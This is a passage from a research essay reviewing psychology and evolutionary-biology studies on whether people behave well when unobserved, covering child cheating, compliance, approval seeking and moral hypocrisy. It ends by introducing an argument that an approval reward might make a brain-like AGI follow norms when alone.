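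Children as young as three cheated more, not less, after hearing that they had a reputation for being smart. Reputation management explains this easily, since a smart child is expected to win and nobody would see her cheat. It explains less easily why a reputation for goodness reduced cheating, because undetected cheating would have left that reputation intact. The five-year-olds may have wanted to keep seeing themselves as good, or they may have imagined their classmates' disappointment. Some may also have suspected that the adult would find out, much as believers in Princess Alice thought she could see them.

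### The forbidden robot

The good-kid experiments measured cheating soon after the praise. Freedman (1965), in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, waited several weeks. He showed schoolboys some toys, including an attractive battery-powered robot, and told each boy not to play with the robot. He threatened some with anger and punishment, and gave others only a mild warning. Then he left each boy alone with the toys, and nearly all of them obeyed.

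Weeks later, another adult gave the boys a test at school and let them play with the same toys while she marked it. Roughly two thirds of the boys who had been threatened severely now played with the robot, compared with roughly three in ten of those threatened mildly. With only about 20 boys in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from 10 to 65 percentage points.

In Freedman's explanation, a boy who stays away from the robot because he fears a furious adult knows why he obeyed. The mild warning is hardly reason enough to give up such a good toy, so a boy who obeys it feels some discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. He can relieve it by deciding that the robot isn't much fun or that playing with it is wrong, and either belief will still affect him after the adult leaves. Psychologists call this effect insufficient justification.

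Freedman also included boys who heard the same threats but had the adult in the room throughout. Among them, the severity of the threat made no difference to their behavior weeks later. These boys had never had to resist the robot alone, so they had no self-restraint to explain. If this result is right, a parent who never leaves a child unsupervised takes away the child's chances to learn self-restraint.

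An earlier experiment supports part of this account. According to OpenTextBC's *changing attitudes by changing behavior*, preschoolers who had obeyed a mild threat liked the forbidden toy less than before, and less than children who had obeyed a harsh threat did. The textbook explains this by self-perception, meaning that children infer what they like from what they did, without needing to feel discomfort. Self-signalling is similar, except that people choose an action partly for what they will infer about themselves from it. Losing interest in a toy does not show that a child has acquired a conscience. Mark Lepper came closer to testing conscience in 1973, when he found that children who had obeyed a mild threat also cheated less in a different game three weeks later.

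The evidence for dissonance theory is weaker than it used to be. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a chapter from an open-science group, explains that researchers came to see free choice as essential to dissonance, because people who feel forced to act have nothing to justify. Vaidis, Mascheretti and colleagues (2024) tested this by having 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays, some arguing against their own views. Those who had been reminded that they were free to refuse changed their opinions no more than those who hadn't. People who argued against their own views did change their opinions more than people who wrote about something neutral, so acting may still affect belief, but not for the reason the theory gives.

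That project studied adults and essays, so it doesn't refute Freedman's finding about boys and threats, but it does make his small 1965 experiment a weak basis for advice to parents. Experiments on rewards give the general idea some independent support. *Why help others?* (2023) describes a study in which toys or other material rewards made 20-month-olds less helpful, while praise did not. So approval may be less likely than a prize to make a child think she helped only to get something.

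### Eager and grudging obedience

Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has spent decades observing how toddlers obey their parents. In *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001), she and her colleagues followed 108 children from 14 to 45 months of age. The researchers distinguish committed compliance, in which a child eagerly adopts the mother's wishes as their own, from situational compliance, in which the child cooperates only while the mother keeps prompting.

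They observed both in a laboratory with two rooms. In a playroom, mothers asked their children to tidy up a large pile of toys. In a second room, furnished like a living room, they told the children not to touch some especially attractive toys on a shelf within easy reach. Coders scored the children's behaviour in 30-second intervals. A toddler showed committed compliance if she moved from one pile to the next without being told, beamed as she dropped toys into the basket, or looked at the shelf and said "no-no toys". A toddler who put away a toy only after a reminder, or stopped touching the shelf but soon drifted back to it, showed situational compliance. The percentages of intervals with each were:

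| Age in months | Leaving toys alone: committed | Leaving toys alone: situational | Tidying up: committed | Tidying up: situational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 40% | 9% | 14% | 14% |
| 22 | 78% | 9% | 21% | 27% |
| 33 | 90% | 4% | 21% | 31% |
| 45 | 85% | 4% | 29% | 32% |

Children learned to restrain themselves long before they did a chore willingly. The five-year-olds in Engelmann's study showed a similar pattern when they were alone. They left another child's sticker in place 76% of the time but gave up a spare one only 11%.

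To test how children behaved unsupervised, the researchers had the mother go into the next room, leaving the child with the forbidden toys for eight minutes. During that time, a woman the child didn't know came in and played with the toys for a minute. When the child was 33 and 45 months old, the mother also left the child to finish tidying alone for five minutes. Children who had shown more committed compliance behaved better in these tests, both at the same age and later. Situational compliance did not predict good behaviour when children were alone.

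At 45 months, children tidied eagerly in 29% of intervals with their mother present and 26% with her absent. The comparison is rough because the coders used shorter intervals when the child was alone, but eager tidying seems to have depended little on her presence.

Temperament predicts some of the difference between children. Fearful toddlers showed more committed compliance, mostly when told to leave the toys alone. Toddlers with more effortful control did too. Effortful control is the ability to hold back an impulse and do something else instead, such as waiting before chewing a sweet already on the tongue. Girls complied more eagerly than boys until about three, but situational compliance did not differ between the sexes.

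Children with different temperaments also seem to need different treatment. In *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments* (1997), Kochanska followed about 100 children from the age of two or three until they were five. Gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in fearful children, perhaps because harsh discipline makes them too anxious to take in the message. In fearless children, a secure and responsive relationship with the mother mattered more. A child who isn't easily frightened may adopt someone's rules only if she wants to please them.

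In *Children's conscience during toddler and preschool years*, Kochanska, Koenig and colleagues report that children who had kept their parents' rules when alone were better adjusted at early school age, partly because they had come to think of themselves as good children. Toddlers who had shown more empathy towards their mothers also did better later, but self-image did not explain why. More recently, Kim and Kochanska, in *The child's history of early stance toward parental socialization*, traced this moral self-image to whether toddlers were receptive or hostile to their parents' guidance. Only sons' hostility towards their fathers predicted a weaker moral self-image.

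### Does approval turn into conscience?

A simple explanation for these findings is that toddlers first obey to please their parents, and that the wish to please gradually becomes a rule they follow for its own sake. *From compliance to self-regulation*, based on 1,364 American children, describes an order consistent with this, from situational to committed compliance and then to self-control without supervision.

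But eager obedience and good behavior alone could also develop in the same children for other reasons. A toddler with strong effortful control, the ability to hold back, will find it easier both to obey cheerfully and to leave toys alone when her mother has gone. Forceful mothers could also produce the link by making children both less eager to obey and less well behaved alone. Kochanska and colleagues found that the link remained after they adjusted for mothers' forcefulness, but they did not adjust for effortful control.

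One of their results counts against a single trait such as self-control or docility as the explanation. Eager tidying with the mother predicted tidying when alone, and eagerly leaving toys untouched predicted leaving them untouched later, but neither behavior predicted the other much. Children seem to adopt particular demands instead of becoming obedient in general, which is close to what Hartshorne and May found in schools.

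The tests in which children were left alone were also not fully private, because the mother was just behind a door and would soon see whether the toys were still on the floor. Even the sign that coders used for commitment is ambiguous, since a toddler who beams as she fills the basket may be hoping that her mother will beam back. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* (2018), a review of many studies, acknowledges that it is hard to tell why a child complies.

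Toddlers help others before they show any concern for reputation, so not all private kindness begins as a wish for approval. In *Young children show negative emotions after failing to help others* (2022), preschoolers slumped and looked unhappy after failing to help someone, whether or not anyone was watching. Shaw's coin tosses show that children can become more concerned with appearances without becoming more honest.

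Culture may matter too. Nearly all the mothers in Kochanska's 2001 study were White and lived in Iowa. Shen and colleagues' review, which includes many studies by Chinese researchers, reports that children show the first signs of concern for their reputation at about three and generally have it at five, much as Western studies do. But *No good deed goes unpunished* (2021) notes that the abilities behind this concern appear differently across societies, and a child can only internalise the standards that the people around her approve of.

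Only the experiments assigned children to treatments at random, so they are the best evidence about causes. They show that a good reputation can reduce cheating for a few minutes when no one is watching, and they suggest that mild pressure can affect behaviour for weeks. None of them followed children for years to see whether a desire for approval had developed into a conscience. Kochanska followed children for years, but she observed how their parents raised them rather than assigning some parents to raise them differently.

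## Why would evolution favour kindness that no one sees?

Toddlers help others before they care who notices, and some adults are kind even in near-complete secrecy. This is puzzling because natural selection spreads traits that help people or their relatives survive and have children. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, give the example of someone who tips a waiter in a foreign town she will never visit again. The waiter is not a relative and can't repay her, and nobody who knows her will hear about the tip. Biologists call this a one-shot encounter because she and the waiter will not meet again. A giver in an anonymous dictator game is in much the same position.

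Evolutionary explanations show why a motive spread, but not what the motive is. Love for children spread because it helped them survive, but parents don't love their children in order to spread their genes. Kindness may likewise have spread because kind people earned good reputations, even if many of them never thought about their reputations.

Qirko (2021), in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, divides researchers on this question into two camps. One holds that people evolved to be genuinely altruistic and emphasises group norms and competition between groups. The other looks for the answer in how individuals make decisions.

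### Minds built for small groups

According to the mismatch hypothesis, human minds evolved in small groups where anonymous one-shot encounters were rare. Someone who shared food could usually expect to meet the other person again, or at least expect the neighbours to hear of it. An impulse to be kind therefore benefited whoever had it, and people still have it in cities and laboratories, much as a taste for sugar that once led people to ripe fruit now leads them to sweets. Terence Burnham and Dominic Johnson defended this view in 2005. Supporters have also cited evidence that people behave better when shown pictures of eyes, but that effect is small at best.

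Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich had already objected to such arguments in 2003, arguing that our ancestors did meet strangers and that people today adjust their behaviour when they know an encounter is anonymous or will not recur. Milinski's students adjusted theirs by giving more under the pseudonym that could earn them something. People who respond this readily to the value of a reputation must be able to tell when they are anonymous.

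People might still adjust too little to anonymity. Their generosity may be guided by a different mental process from the one behind their answers to an experimenter, so a player can sincerely say that a game is anonymous and still act on a gut feeling that it isn't. This defence makes the hypothesis hard to test, because almost any amount of adjustment would be consistent with it.

### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

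A second explanation holds even if people understand their situation correctly. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication*, describe a tired traveller who refuses to share a cab with a stranger at an airport. At a job interview the next day, he finds that the stranger is head of the department. He had good reason to think they would never meet again, but refusing did him far more harm than the small inconvenience of sharing the cab would have.

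Suppose that kindness costs 1, and that one encounter in ten leads to a relationship worth 15 to the person who was kind. Kindness pays on average when

p × V > c,

where p is the chance that a relationship follows, V is its value and c is the cost of being kind. Here 0.10 × 15 = 1.5, so each kind act brings an average net gain of 0.5, although nine in ten bring nothing. Kindness would still just pay if the chance were 7%, but not if it were 6%.

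Delton, Krasnow and colleagues used computer simulations to test whether natural selection would produce such kindness (*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, 2011). In each generation, 500 agents met in pairs, some only once and others repeatedly. In each round, an agent could give up 1 point to give its partner a larger benefit. Agents couldn't be sure whether they would meet again, but each saw a clue that was usually right. Agents that cooperated helped in the first round and then copied their partner's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. The others never helped. Agents that gained more points had more offspring, and each simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

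At the start, agents almost never cooperated when they believed that an encounter was one-shot. Each inherited a number that set how often it would cooperate despite that belief, and this number could mutate. When half of all encounters were one-shot and the benefit was three times the cost, it evolved to these levels:

| Chance that a belief in a one-shot encounter was wrong | Average length of repeated encounters | Cooperation despite the belief |
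|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

In the last row, agents cooperated nearly half the time in encounters they believed were one-shot, a belief that was right 93% of the time. This happened because a ten-round relationship leaves nine rounds after the first, each with a net gain of 2, for a total of 18. A 7% chance of gaining 18 is worth a little over 1.2, slightly more than the 1 an agent loses by cooperating. The true gain is smaller, because the partner does not always cooperate.

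In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to conclude that an encounter was one-shot could evolve. It rose so high that they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot encounters. One-shot cooperation failed to evolve mainly where benefits were small and relationships were short.

Delton and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to acts that seem unobserved, since people can also be wrong about whether anyone is watching. A man who leaves $10 alone because of a 1% chance of disgrace works out the odds for himself. In the simulations, natural selection has already shaped agents' willingness to cooperate according to the odds, so an agent may cooperate even when it believes it has nothing to gain.

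*We'll Meet Again*, a study of social contact, supports the premise that true one-shot encounters are rare. Its analysis implies that people who have had contact only once in the past 30 days still have some chance of meeting again. But meeting again helps a giver only if the other person knows who gave. Delton and colleagues assumed that partners recognise each other, and they did not simulate unobserved acts. Players in a double-blind dictator game can't recognise each other.

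Matthew Zefferman repeated the simulation in 2014 and got the same result. But when he let a different mix of strategies compete, one-shot cooperation did not evolve, and he concluded that an explanation also needs cultural selection. Delton and Krasnow reply that in those versions, defecting in the first round was the best choice even for an agent that was certain the relationship would last. An agent that mistakes a long relationship for a single encounter then loses nothing, so their own model also predicts defection.

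The reply is sound, but Delton and Krasnow acknowledge that they assumed people reciprocate and asked only what uncertainty would add. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021) object in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* that tit-for-tat is not stable in the long run, and that this kind of reciprocity quickly collapses when more than two people interact.

### Trusting people who don't calculate

Kindness may also benefit people by making them worth trusting. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as love commit people to behaving well, and that others can see this commitment. A man who plainly loves a woman is unlikely to leave her if she falls ill, which makes him a better man to marry. Critics replied that people could evolve to fall in love and still be unfaithful later.

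Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, developed a related theory that needs no binding commitment. In their game, player 1 receives a sealed envelope in each round, showing how much she could gain by betraying player 2. She may look inside before deciding whether to cooperate. Player 2 sees whether she looked and what she did, and then decides whether to continue the relationship. Cooperating without looking can be stable if

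a/(1 − w) ≥ p × c_l + (1 − p) × c_h.

Here a is what she earns in each round by cooperating, and w is the chance of another round if player 2 wants to continue. The temptation is low (c_l) with probability p and high (c_h) otherwise.

Suppose she earns $1 a round and w is 90%, which makes the relationship worth $10. Betrayal would gain her $2 in 90% of rounds and $40 in the rest. If she looks, she will betray player 2 whenever she sees $40. If she doesn't look, the average temptation is 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $40 = $5.80, which is less than $10, so she does better to keep cooperating. When an occasional betrayal would harm player 2 more than all the other rounds help him, he should stay only with a partner who doesn't look. Mutual distrust is always stable too, so the theory explains how such trust can last but doesn't guarantee that it will arise.

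In a variation of the game, looking tells player 1 how likely the relationship is to continue. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak suggest that people learned or evolved not to consider who is watching, so that others can rely on them even when nobody is. They cite an experiment in which people cooperated more with someone who had helped a third person without expecting that anyone could repay the help. In another, people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet at once than of someone who hesitated.

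This differs from the ignorance of Kuang's dictators, who avoided learning how their choice would affect someone else. A friend is easier to trust if she ignores what she might lose, but harder to trust if she ignores how she might harm others.

The theory depends on other people being able to tell who has calculated before agreeing to help. A colleague who asks how long a paper is before agreeing to proofread it shows that he is calculating, and a slow answer may show the same. But no one can see whether a person alone with a lost wallet stops to calculate. She gains nothing by not calculating, so the theory explains her returning the wallet only if not calculating is a habit too deep to switch off when she is alone.

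*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) found that people were less likely to calculate the cost of helping when others could see how they decided. Observers also placed more trust in people who helped without calculating than in those who calculated first. If people calculate more in private, they avoid it in public partly to manage their reputation. However, the one replication attempt listed by FORRT failed.

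### A habit carried over from daily life

David Rand, one of Jordan's co-authors, has proposed a simpler explanation, the social heuristics hypothesis. Cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, where they meet again and hear about one another, so it becomes a habit. They bring the habit into the laboratory, where cooperating doesn't benefit them, and drop it only if they stop to think. A person can learn such a habit from their own experience, unlike an ancestral impulse.

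If Rand is right, people who have to decide quickly should be more generous than people who have time to reason. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported this pattern in a public goods game in 2012. Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of their experiments in 2017, with 3,596 participants. Those who had to decide within ten seconds contributed 0.4 percentage points less, on average, than those who had to wait.

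About two thirds of the people in the hurried group had taken longer than ten seconds. When the researchers left out everyone who broke the time limits, as the original analysis had done, the hurried group contributed about ten points more. But people who decide quickly may differ from those who don't, so removing the slow ones undoes the random assignment. Comparing everyone is the better test, and it shows no evidence that hurrying makes people more generous. People may still cooperate out of habit, if the habit also guides their slower decisions.

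### Norms that spread through culture

The theories so far explain kindness by what individuals gain from it. Herbert Gintis argued in 2003 that people instead evolved a general capacity to internalise norms, because most of what they learn from others is useful. Rules about helping others can then spread along with the useful ones, even when helping leaves the helper worse off. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* adds that internalised norms spare people the effort of weighing up each case and help them resist temptation.

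Odouard and colleagues doubt that people would copy so indiscriminately. People can easily see what they stand to lose by going to war or passing up a chance to steal, so someone who copies others to learn what works has little reason to copy either behaviour.

Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, simulated agents who could join in collective work and punish those who didn't. The agents placed no value on norms at first, but the capacity to value a norm for its own sake evolved under a wide range of conditions. It evolved much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders than when they promoted only participation. Agents usually internalised norms to an intermediate degree, but in some cases a few were willing to make extreme sacrifices for their group, or were completely unaffected by norms. Kido and Takezawa,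 in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, also conclude that norms encourage internalisation when they prioritise punishment over cooperation.

But Gavrilets and Richerson let agents punish any free rider, so their model does not explain good conduct that nobody sees. Odouard and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which about half of all actions went unseen and agents knew their chances of being seen. An agent who was seen not contributing lost its share of what the group produced. Agents contributed when

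p × B ≥ (1 − π) × c,

where p is the chance of being seen, B is the share an agent could lose, c is the cost of contributing, and π is its inclination to contribute regardless of who is watching.

Suppose the share is worth 2 and contributing costs 1. An agent with a π of 0 contributes only if the chance of being seen is at least 50%. With a π of 0.6 that threshold falls to 20%, and with a π of 1 the agent contributes even when nobody can see. As π rises from 0 to 1, the agent's behaviour shifts from something like reputation management to following an internalised norm.

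Some agents were internalisers, whose π rose towards 1 while most of their group cooperated and fell towards 0 otherwise. They started as 2% of the population and never became a majority. Their average share ranged from almost zero to about a third. When cooperation was neither very profitable nor nearly worthless, they usually at least doubled the cooperation that did not come from random mistakes. Their effect was greatest when they made up about 10% of the population.

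Most of the increase came from other agents. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a cooperative group has more to share, so even selfish agents have more to lose if others catch them. Because these internalisers follow the majority, they are more like the people in Gächter's traffic-light task who waited only if enough others did than like those who always waited.

### When groups compete

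Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, question whether either repeated encounters or competition between groups alone could have made people cooperative. In their simulations, agents could give a partner any part of what they had, and the partner received double. Being able to vary the amount allowed ambiguous reciprocity, their term for giving back more than a stingy partner gave but less than a generous partner gave. For example, an agent might answer a gift of 2 with 4, and a gift of 9 with 6.

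When agents met repeatedly but groups did not compete, cooperation spread at first. Then ambiguous strategies invaded, and agents that always gave back less than they received replaced them. If this result is right, it undermines the argument from uncertainty, because kindness to strangers can't be a by-product of cooperative relationships that didn't last.

Competition between groups also failed to produce cooperation on its own unless few agents could migrate, the richer group won almost every contest, and agents couldn't carry their gains to another group before the contest. But repeated encounters and group competition together often produced high levels of cooperation within groups. Competition gave an advantage to groups that had not yet lost their cooperative strategies.

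Efferson and colleagues compared these results with a one-shot game played by Ngenika and Perepka people in Papua New Guinea. Players made large first gifts to members of their own group and tended to return more than they received. They made smaller first gifts to members of the other group and tended to return less than they received. Only the combined model reliably predicted this pattern.

The match is impressive, but it was found in only one place, and people could learn to favour their own group without having evolved to do so. Efferson and colleagues also acknowledge that much of ancestral social life will remain unknown. If their account is right, people evolved to be kind mainly to their own group. Experiments in which all the players are students at one university may therefore overstate how kind people are to strangers in general.

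### Would private kindness fade?

The theories make different predictions about a person who learns for certain that nobody will ever know what she does:

| Explanation | What should happen to her private kindness |
|---|---|
| Mismatch | Little change, if her impulses don't respond to what she knows |
| Uncertainty | It weakens as the evidence of secrecy grows stronger, but may not disappear |
| Trust in people who don't calculate | No change while she avoids thinking about who is watching |
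| Habit from daily life | Little change at first, then it fades as she learns that kindness no longer pays |
| Internalised norm | No change, unless she stops believing that others keep the norm |

The simulations by Delton and colleagues illustrate the second row. When relationships lasted ten rounds, cooperation among agents who believed an encounter was one-shot rose to 96% in populations where that belief was wrong 16% of the time, but only to 47% where it was wrong 7% of the time. However, these populations evolved separately, and no agent changed its disposition during its lifetime. A person born with the more generous disposition might keep it for life, even if it stopped being advantageous.

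Only the habit explanation clearly predicts that people become less kind as they gain experience of acting unobserved. The closest evidence comes from the studies of private die rolls and coin tosses, which have mixed results on whether people lie more as they repeat the task. Most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour or two, which is too short to show how years of acting unobserved would affect people.

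## Do the people who care most about approval behave worst in private?

The average effect of being observed doesn't show whether the people who most want approval change their behavior the most when watched. The same average could result from everyone changing a little or from a few approval seekers changing a lot.

A wide gap also doesn't mean that someone behaves badly when alone. A strong wish for approval might add to a person's conscience, so that she behaves as well as anyone in private and better than most in public. Or it might crowd conscience out, so that she does good only when someone can admire it. With invented figures:

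| | Private gift | Public gift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak wish for approval | $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| Strong wish that adds to conscience | $2.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Strong wish that crowds out conscience | $1.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |

The gap is the same in the last two rows, so researchers have to compare how people behave in private as well as how much they change in public.

### Thanks on a Facebook wall

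Denis, Pecheux and Warlop (2020), in *When Public Recognition Inhibits Prosocial Behavior*, come closest to making this comparison. They recruited people through sports pages on Facebook and measured their need for social approval with 20 questions. They then offered each person €5, which the person could keep or give to one of ten charities. Some expected no thanks for giving. Others knew that the charity would post a thank-you message on their Facebook wall. In a second experiment, participants decided whether to give away €2 of the €5. The money was fictitious, but they learned this only afterwards. The percentages who gave were:

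| Need for approval | First experiment: no thanks | First experiment: public thanks | Second experiment: no thanks | Second experiment: public thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 0% | 52% | 25% |
| High | 3% | 45% | 29% | 83% |

People with a high need for approval gave far more often when their friends would hear of it. They also gave less often than the other participants when nobody would. Each group had only about 30 people, so either of the two differences in private giving could be due to chance, but a test that combines them gives a p-value of about 0.02.

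Public thanks put off people with a low need for approval. When they could decline the thank-you message, 77% of them gave, and none accepted the message. Denis and colleagues suggest that these people are trying to avoid disapproval, which would mean they also care about other people's opinions.

The questionnaire may explain why the approval seekers gave so little in private. Some of its questions measure Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, and a manipulative person would probably give little in private however much he wanted approval. The result is also complicated by a third group in the first experiment, who expected a private email of thanks from the charity's fundraising manager. In this group, 26% of those with a high need for approval gave, compared with 20% of those with a low need, so an audience of one grateful person may be enough to motivate approval seekers.

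Older research on approval and cheating, such as Millham's 1974 study of cheating after success and failure, relied on the Marlowe–Crowne scale. People score high on it by claiming to behave better than almost anyone does. Denis and colleagues avoided the scale because critics think it may measure defensiveness instead of a wish for approval. A student who cheats and then denies ever doing anything wrong would score high even if he didn't care whether people liked him. So a link between these scores and cheating is weak evidence that wanting approval makes people cheat.

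### Generosity without an audience effect

Researchers can also test whether people who respond unusually little to an audience are less generous in private. Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011) did this with autistic adults in *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*. According to The Transmitter's *Peer pressure*, 10 autistic adults and 11 others each received $45 and answered 50 requests to give some of it to UNICEF. One request might cost the participant $4 and bring the charity $16, while another cost $16 and brought only $4. The researchers carried out one of the decisions, chosen at random.

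In another version, the researchers blamed a computer error and said someone would have to watch and record the choices. The non-autistic adults then agreed to more requests. The autistic adults did not, and if anything gave slightly less. Both groups did better on a simple attention test when someone was watching, so the autistic adults had noticed the observer.

Discover's *Unlike the Rest of Us, Autistics Don't Act Like Angels* reports that the two groups gave about the same when alone. If people gave only to protect their reputations, the group that ignored the observer should have given very little. The result suggests that generosity and concern for reputation are separate motives, and that a person can be generous while caring little about reputation. It also counts against crowding out, which predicts that the group more concerned with reputation would give less in private.

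But the experiment had only 10 people in one group and 11 in the other, so it could reliably detect only a very large difference in private giving, of about 1.3 standard deviations. In *Reduced social preferences in autism* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2012), 16 autistic adults gave less overall to 50 charities than a comparison group did, and the gap was largest for charities that help people.

Izuma and colleagues concluded that autistic people lack the ability to consider what others think of them. A later experiment with 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults, *Reputation management* (2013), casts doubt on this. The autistic adults again gave no more to charity when watched. But when the observer could later give them money, both groups gave the observer more when watched, though the autistic adults' increase was smaller. Autistic people may be able to manage their reputations but expect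 less in return. The review *Audience effects* adds that about 30% of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people respond more to an audience.

The difference between the groups did not appear in children. In *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, Cage, Bird and Pellicano (2016) had 33 autistic and 33 non-autistic children, aged about 7 to 14, play ten dictator games unobserved and ten while another child wrote down their choices. Neither group gave more when watched.

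Hu, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, tested temptation as well as generosity. In half the decisions, 19 autistic and 28 non-autistic people, aged 14 to 25, could give up money to help a children's charity. Neither autism nor a witness made a clear difference here. In the other half, participants could earn small sums if money also went to a group that exterminates street animals. The autistic participants refused these offers much more often, and the difference was clearest in private. Only the non-autistic participants refused somewhat more often when a witness could see their choices.

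People who respond little to an audience can therefore behave strictly in private. However, the autistic participants may have cared more about the animals or applied a rule more rigidly. Autism affects much more than concern for reputation, so none of these comparisons separates the effect of wanting approval from other differences.

### Egoists, altruists and moral identity

In *Altruism and Indirect Reciprocity*, Simpson and Willer (2008) classified people as egoists or altruists before observing their behavior. Egoists helped others only when it could improve their reputations and bring them later benefits. Altruists tended to help in both cases. The egoists therefore behaved worse in private, and their public and private behavior differed more.

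But egoists are not necessarily approval seekers. A man who helps because he expects to be repaid may not care whether anyone likes him. Altruists also have less room to improve when observed, since they already give a lot in private. The same problem affects the finding that observation most influenced the least generous of Izuma's non-autistic participants. Some of them may also have given unusually little by chance when alone, and would then probably have given more the second time even without an observer.

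In a second experiment, people were less inclined to reward good deeds that could have improved the helper's reputation. Egoists discounted such deeds more than altruists did, which fits Simpson and Willer's argument that altruists pay less attention to the benefits of a good reputation.

Questionnaires on moral identity come closer to separating private conscience from a wish to be seen as good. Aquino and Reed (2002) treat moral identity as one way people regulate their own behaviour. Researchers measure both internalisation, which is how central being moral is to a person's private sense of self, and symbolisation, which is how much the person shows it to others, for example through the groups she joins.

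*When does recognition increase charitable behavior?* (Winterich, Mittal and Aquino, 2013) reports three studies of donations and volunteering in which recognition increased giving among people who scored high on symbolisation and low on internalisation. People who scored high on internalisation did not respond to recognition, whether or not they also liked to display their morality. According to Penn State's description of a related study by Winterich and others, people low in both are unlikely to give even if promised recognition.

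The results suggest that displaying morality widens the gap between public and private behavior mainly when private commitment is weak. If the wish to display one's morality always crowded out conscience, few people should score high on both parts and remain unaffected by recognition. But people who want to look good may also exaggerate how much morality matters to them, which would make the comparison less clear.

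### A coin that favours the person who tosses it

Some people want to look fair without making the sacrifices fairness requires. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) calls this moral hypocrisy. The researchers asked female students to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to another participant, who did not really exist. One task had positive consequences, and the other was dull. In the first experiment, 16 of 20 students took the better task, but only one said afterwards that this was the moral choice.

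In the second, the instructions suggested tossing a coin as a fair method, and 10 of the 20 students did. Nine of those ten took the better task, as did nine of the ten who hadn't tossed. With a fair coin, at least nine out of ten people would win the toss only about 1% of the time. If five of the students lost the toss, four of them ignored the result. Some may have intended to follow the result until they lost.

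Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, repeated the procedure with 161 students. The better task earned raffle tickets for a $30 gift card. Of the 81 students who tossed the coin, 70% took the better task, compared with 79% of those who didn't toss. The earlier formula for private coin tosses implies that about 40% of those who lost the toss ignored the result, half the share who did so in Batson's small experiment.

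In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) had found that this cheating disappeared when students faced a mirror. Defever put some students in a booth with 13 mirrors, and 70% of those who tossed the coin still took the better task, compared with 68% without mirrors.

How far the cheats deceive themselves is unclear. Lonnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (*Moral hypocrisy*, 2014) found in experiments with 256 people that participants would let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. According to a Tinbergen Institute announcement of a talk on this research, only 4 of 32 dictators chose a coin toss they couldn't rig. This suggests that many dictators knew they wanted the coin in order to cheat.

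Defever's students also seemed to recognise the difference between winning the toss and ignoring its result. They rated how moral their decision was on a nine-point scale. Those who won the toss and took the better task averaged 7.7, while those who lost and took it anyway averaged 5.1, not much above the 4.3 of those who took it without tossing. By contrast, Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy*, found no support for the idea that people who toss the coin rate themselves as more moral because some of them won honestly.

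The dictators who hid behind the coin in Lonnqvist's research tended to value conformity, which the working-paper version of *Moral hypocrisy* takes as a sign of wanting to appear moral to others. Dictators who valued kindness and the welfare of all people were more likely to act with integrity. These results link concern for appearances to private cheating, but only dictators who want to look fair have a reason to hide behind a coin. Those who don't care how they look can simply take the money, which leaves the recipient no better off.

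### Does wanting approval weaken conscience?

There is fairly good evidence that approval seekers have a wider gap between public and private behavior, but much weaker evidence that they behave worse in private. In Denis's experiments, about three quarters of the difference between the two groups' gaps came from public giving. The rest came from private giving, and the Machiavellianism questions may explain that part. Rotella's test of individual differences adds little, because in that experiment even real publicity did not clearly change how much people gave.

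A weak conscience may also explain the gap between public and private behavior. People who feel little private obligation have few reasons to behave well except other people's opinions, so they will behave much worse when unobserved, even if wanting approval hasn't weakened their conscience. This would explain the behavior of Simpson and Willer's egoists and Winterich's donors at least as well as crowding out does. People who are indifferent to approval don't necessarily behave well in private either, and Byrnes suggests that sociopathy may involve an unusually weak Approval Reward.

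In general, a wish for approval seems more likely to add to conscience than to crowd it out, but none of these studies directly tests one idea against the other. A better study would first measure people's wish for approval with questions that don't also measure manipulation and defensiveness. Weeks later, it would measure the same people's private and public conduct in separate sessions, in random order.

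When decisions are completely private, researchers can't link them to people's questionnaires. They could instead run separate sessions for people with high and low scores and compare only the groups' totals. They would need about 360 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40% giving in private.

Even that study would not show whether wanting approval caused the difference. To test this, a charity could publicly thank a random half of its new volunteers for several months and then stop, while giving the other half no public thanks. If the thanks made volunteers want approval more, and this crowded out conscience, the thanked volunteers should then do less in private than the others. If wanting approval only adds to conscience, both groups should do about the same amount in private.

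## How could a reward for approval make an AGI follow norms when alone?

Programmers could write a desire for approval into the reward function of a brain-like AGI, whereas researchers can't easily strengthen or weaken that desire in people. Byrnes thinks this desire might lead the AGI to behave well even when nobody is watching. His argument relies on a theory of how the human brain turns other people's praise into private pride.

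### How a brain learns what to want

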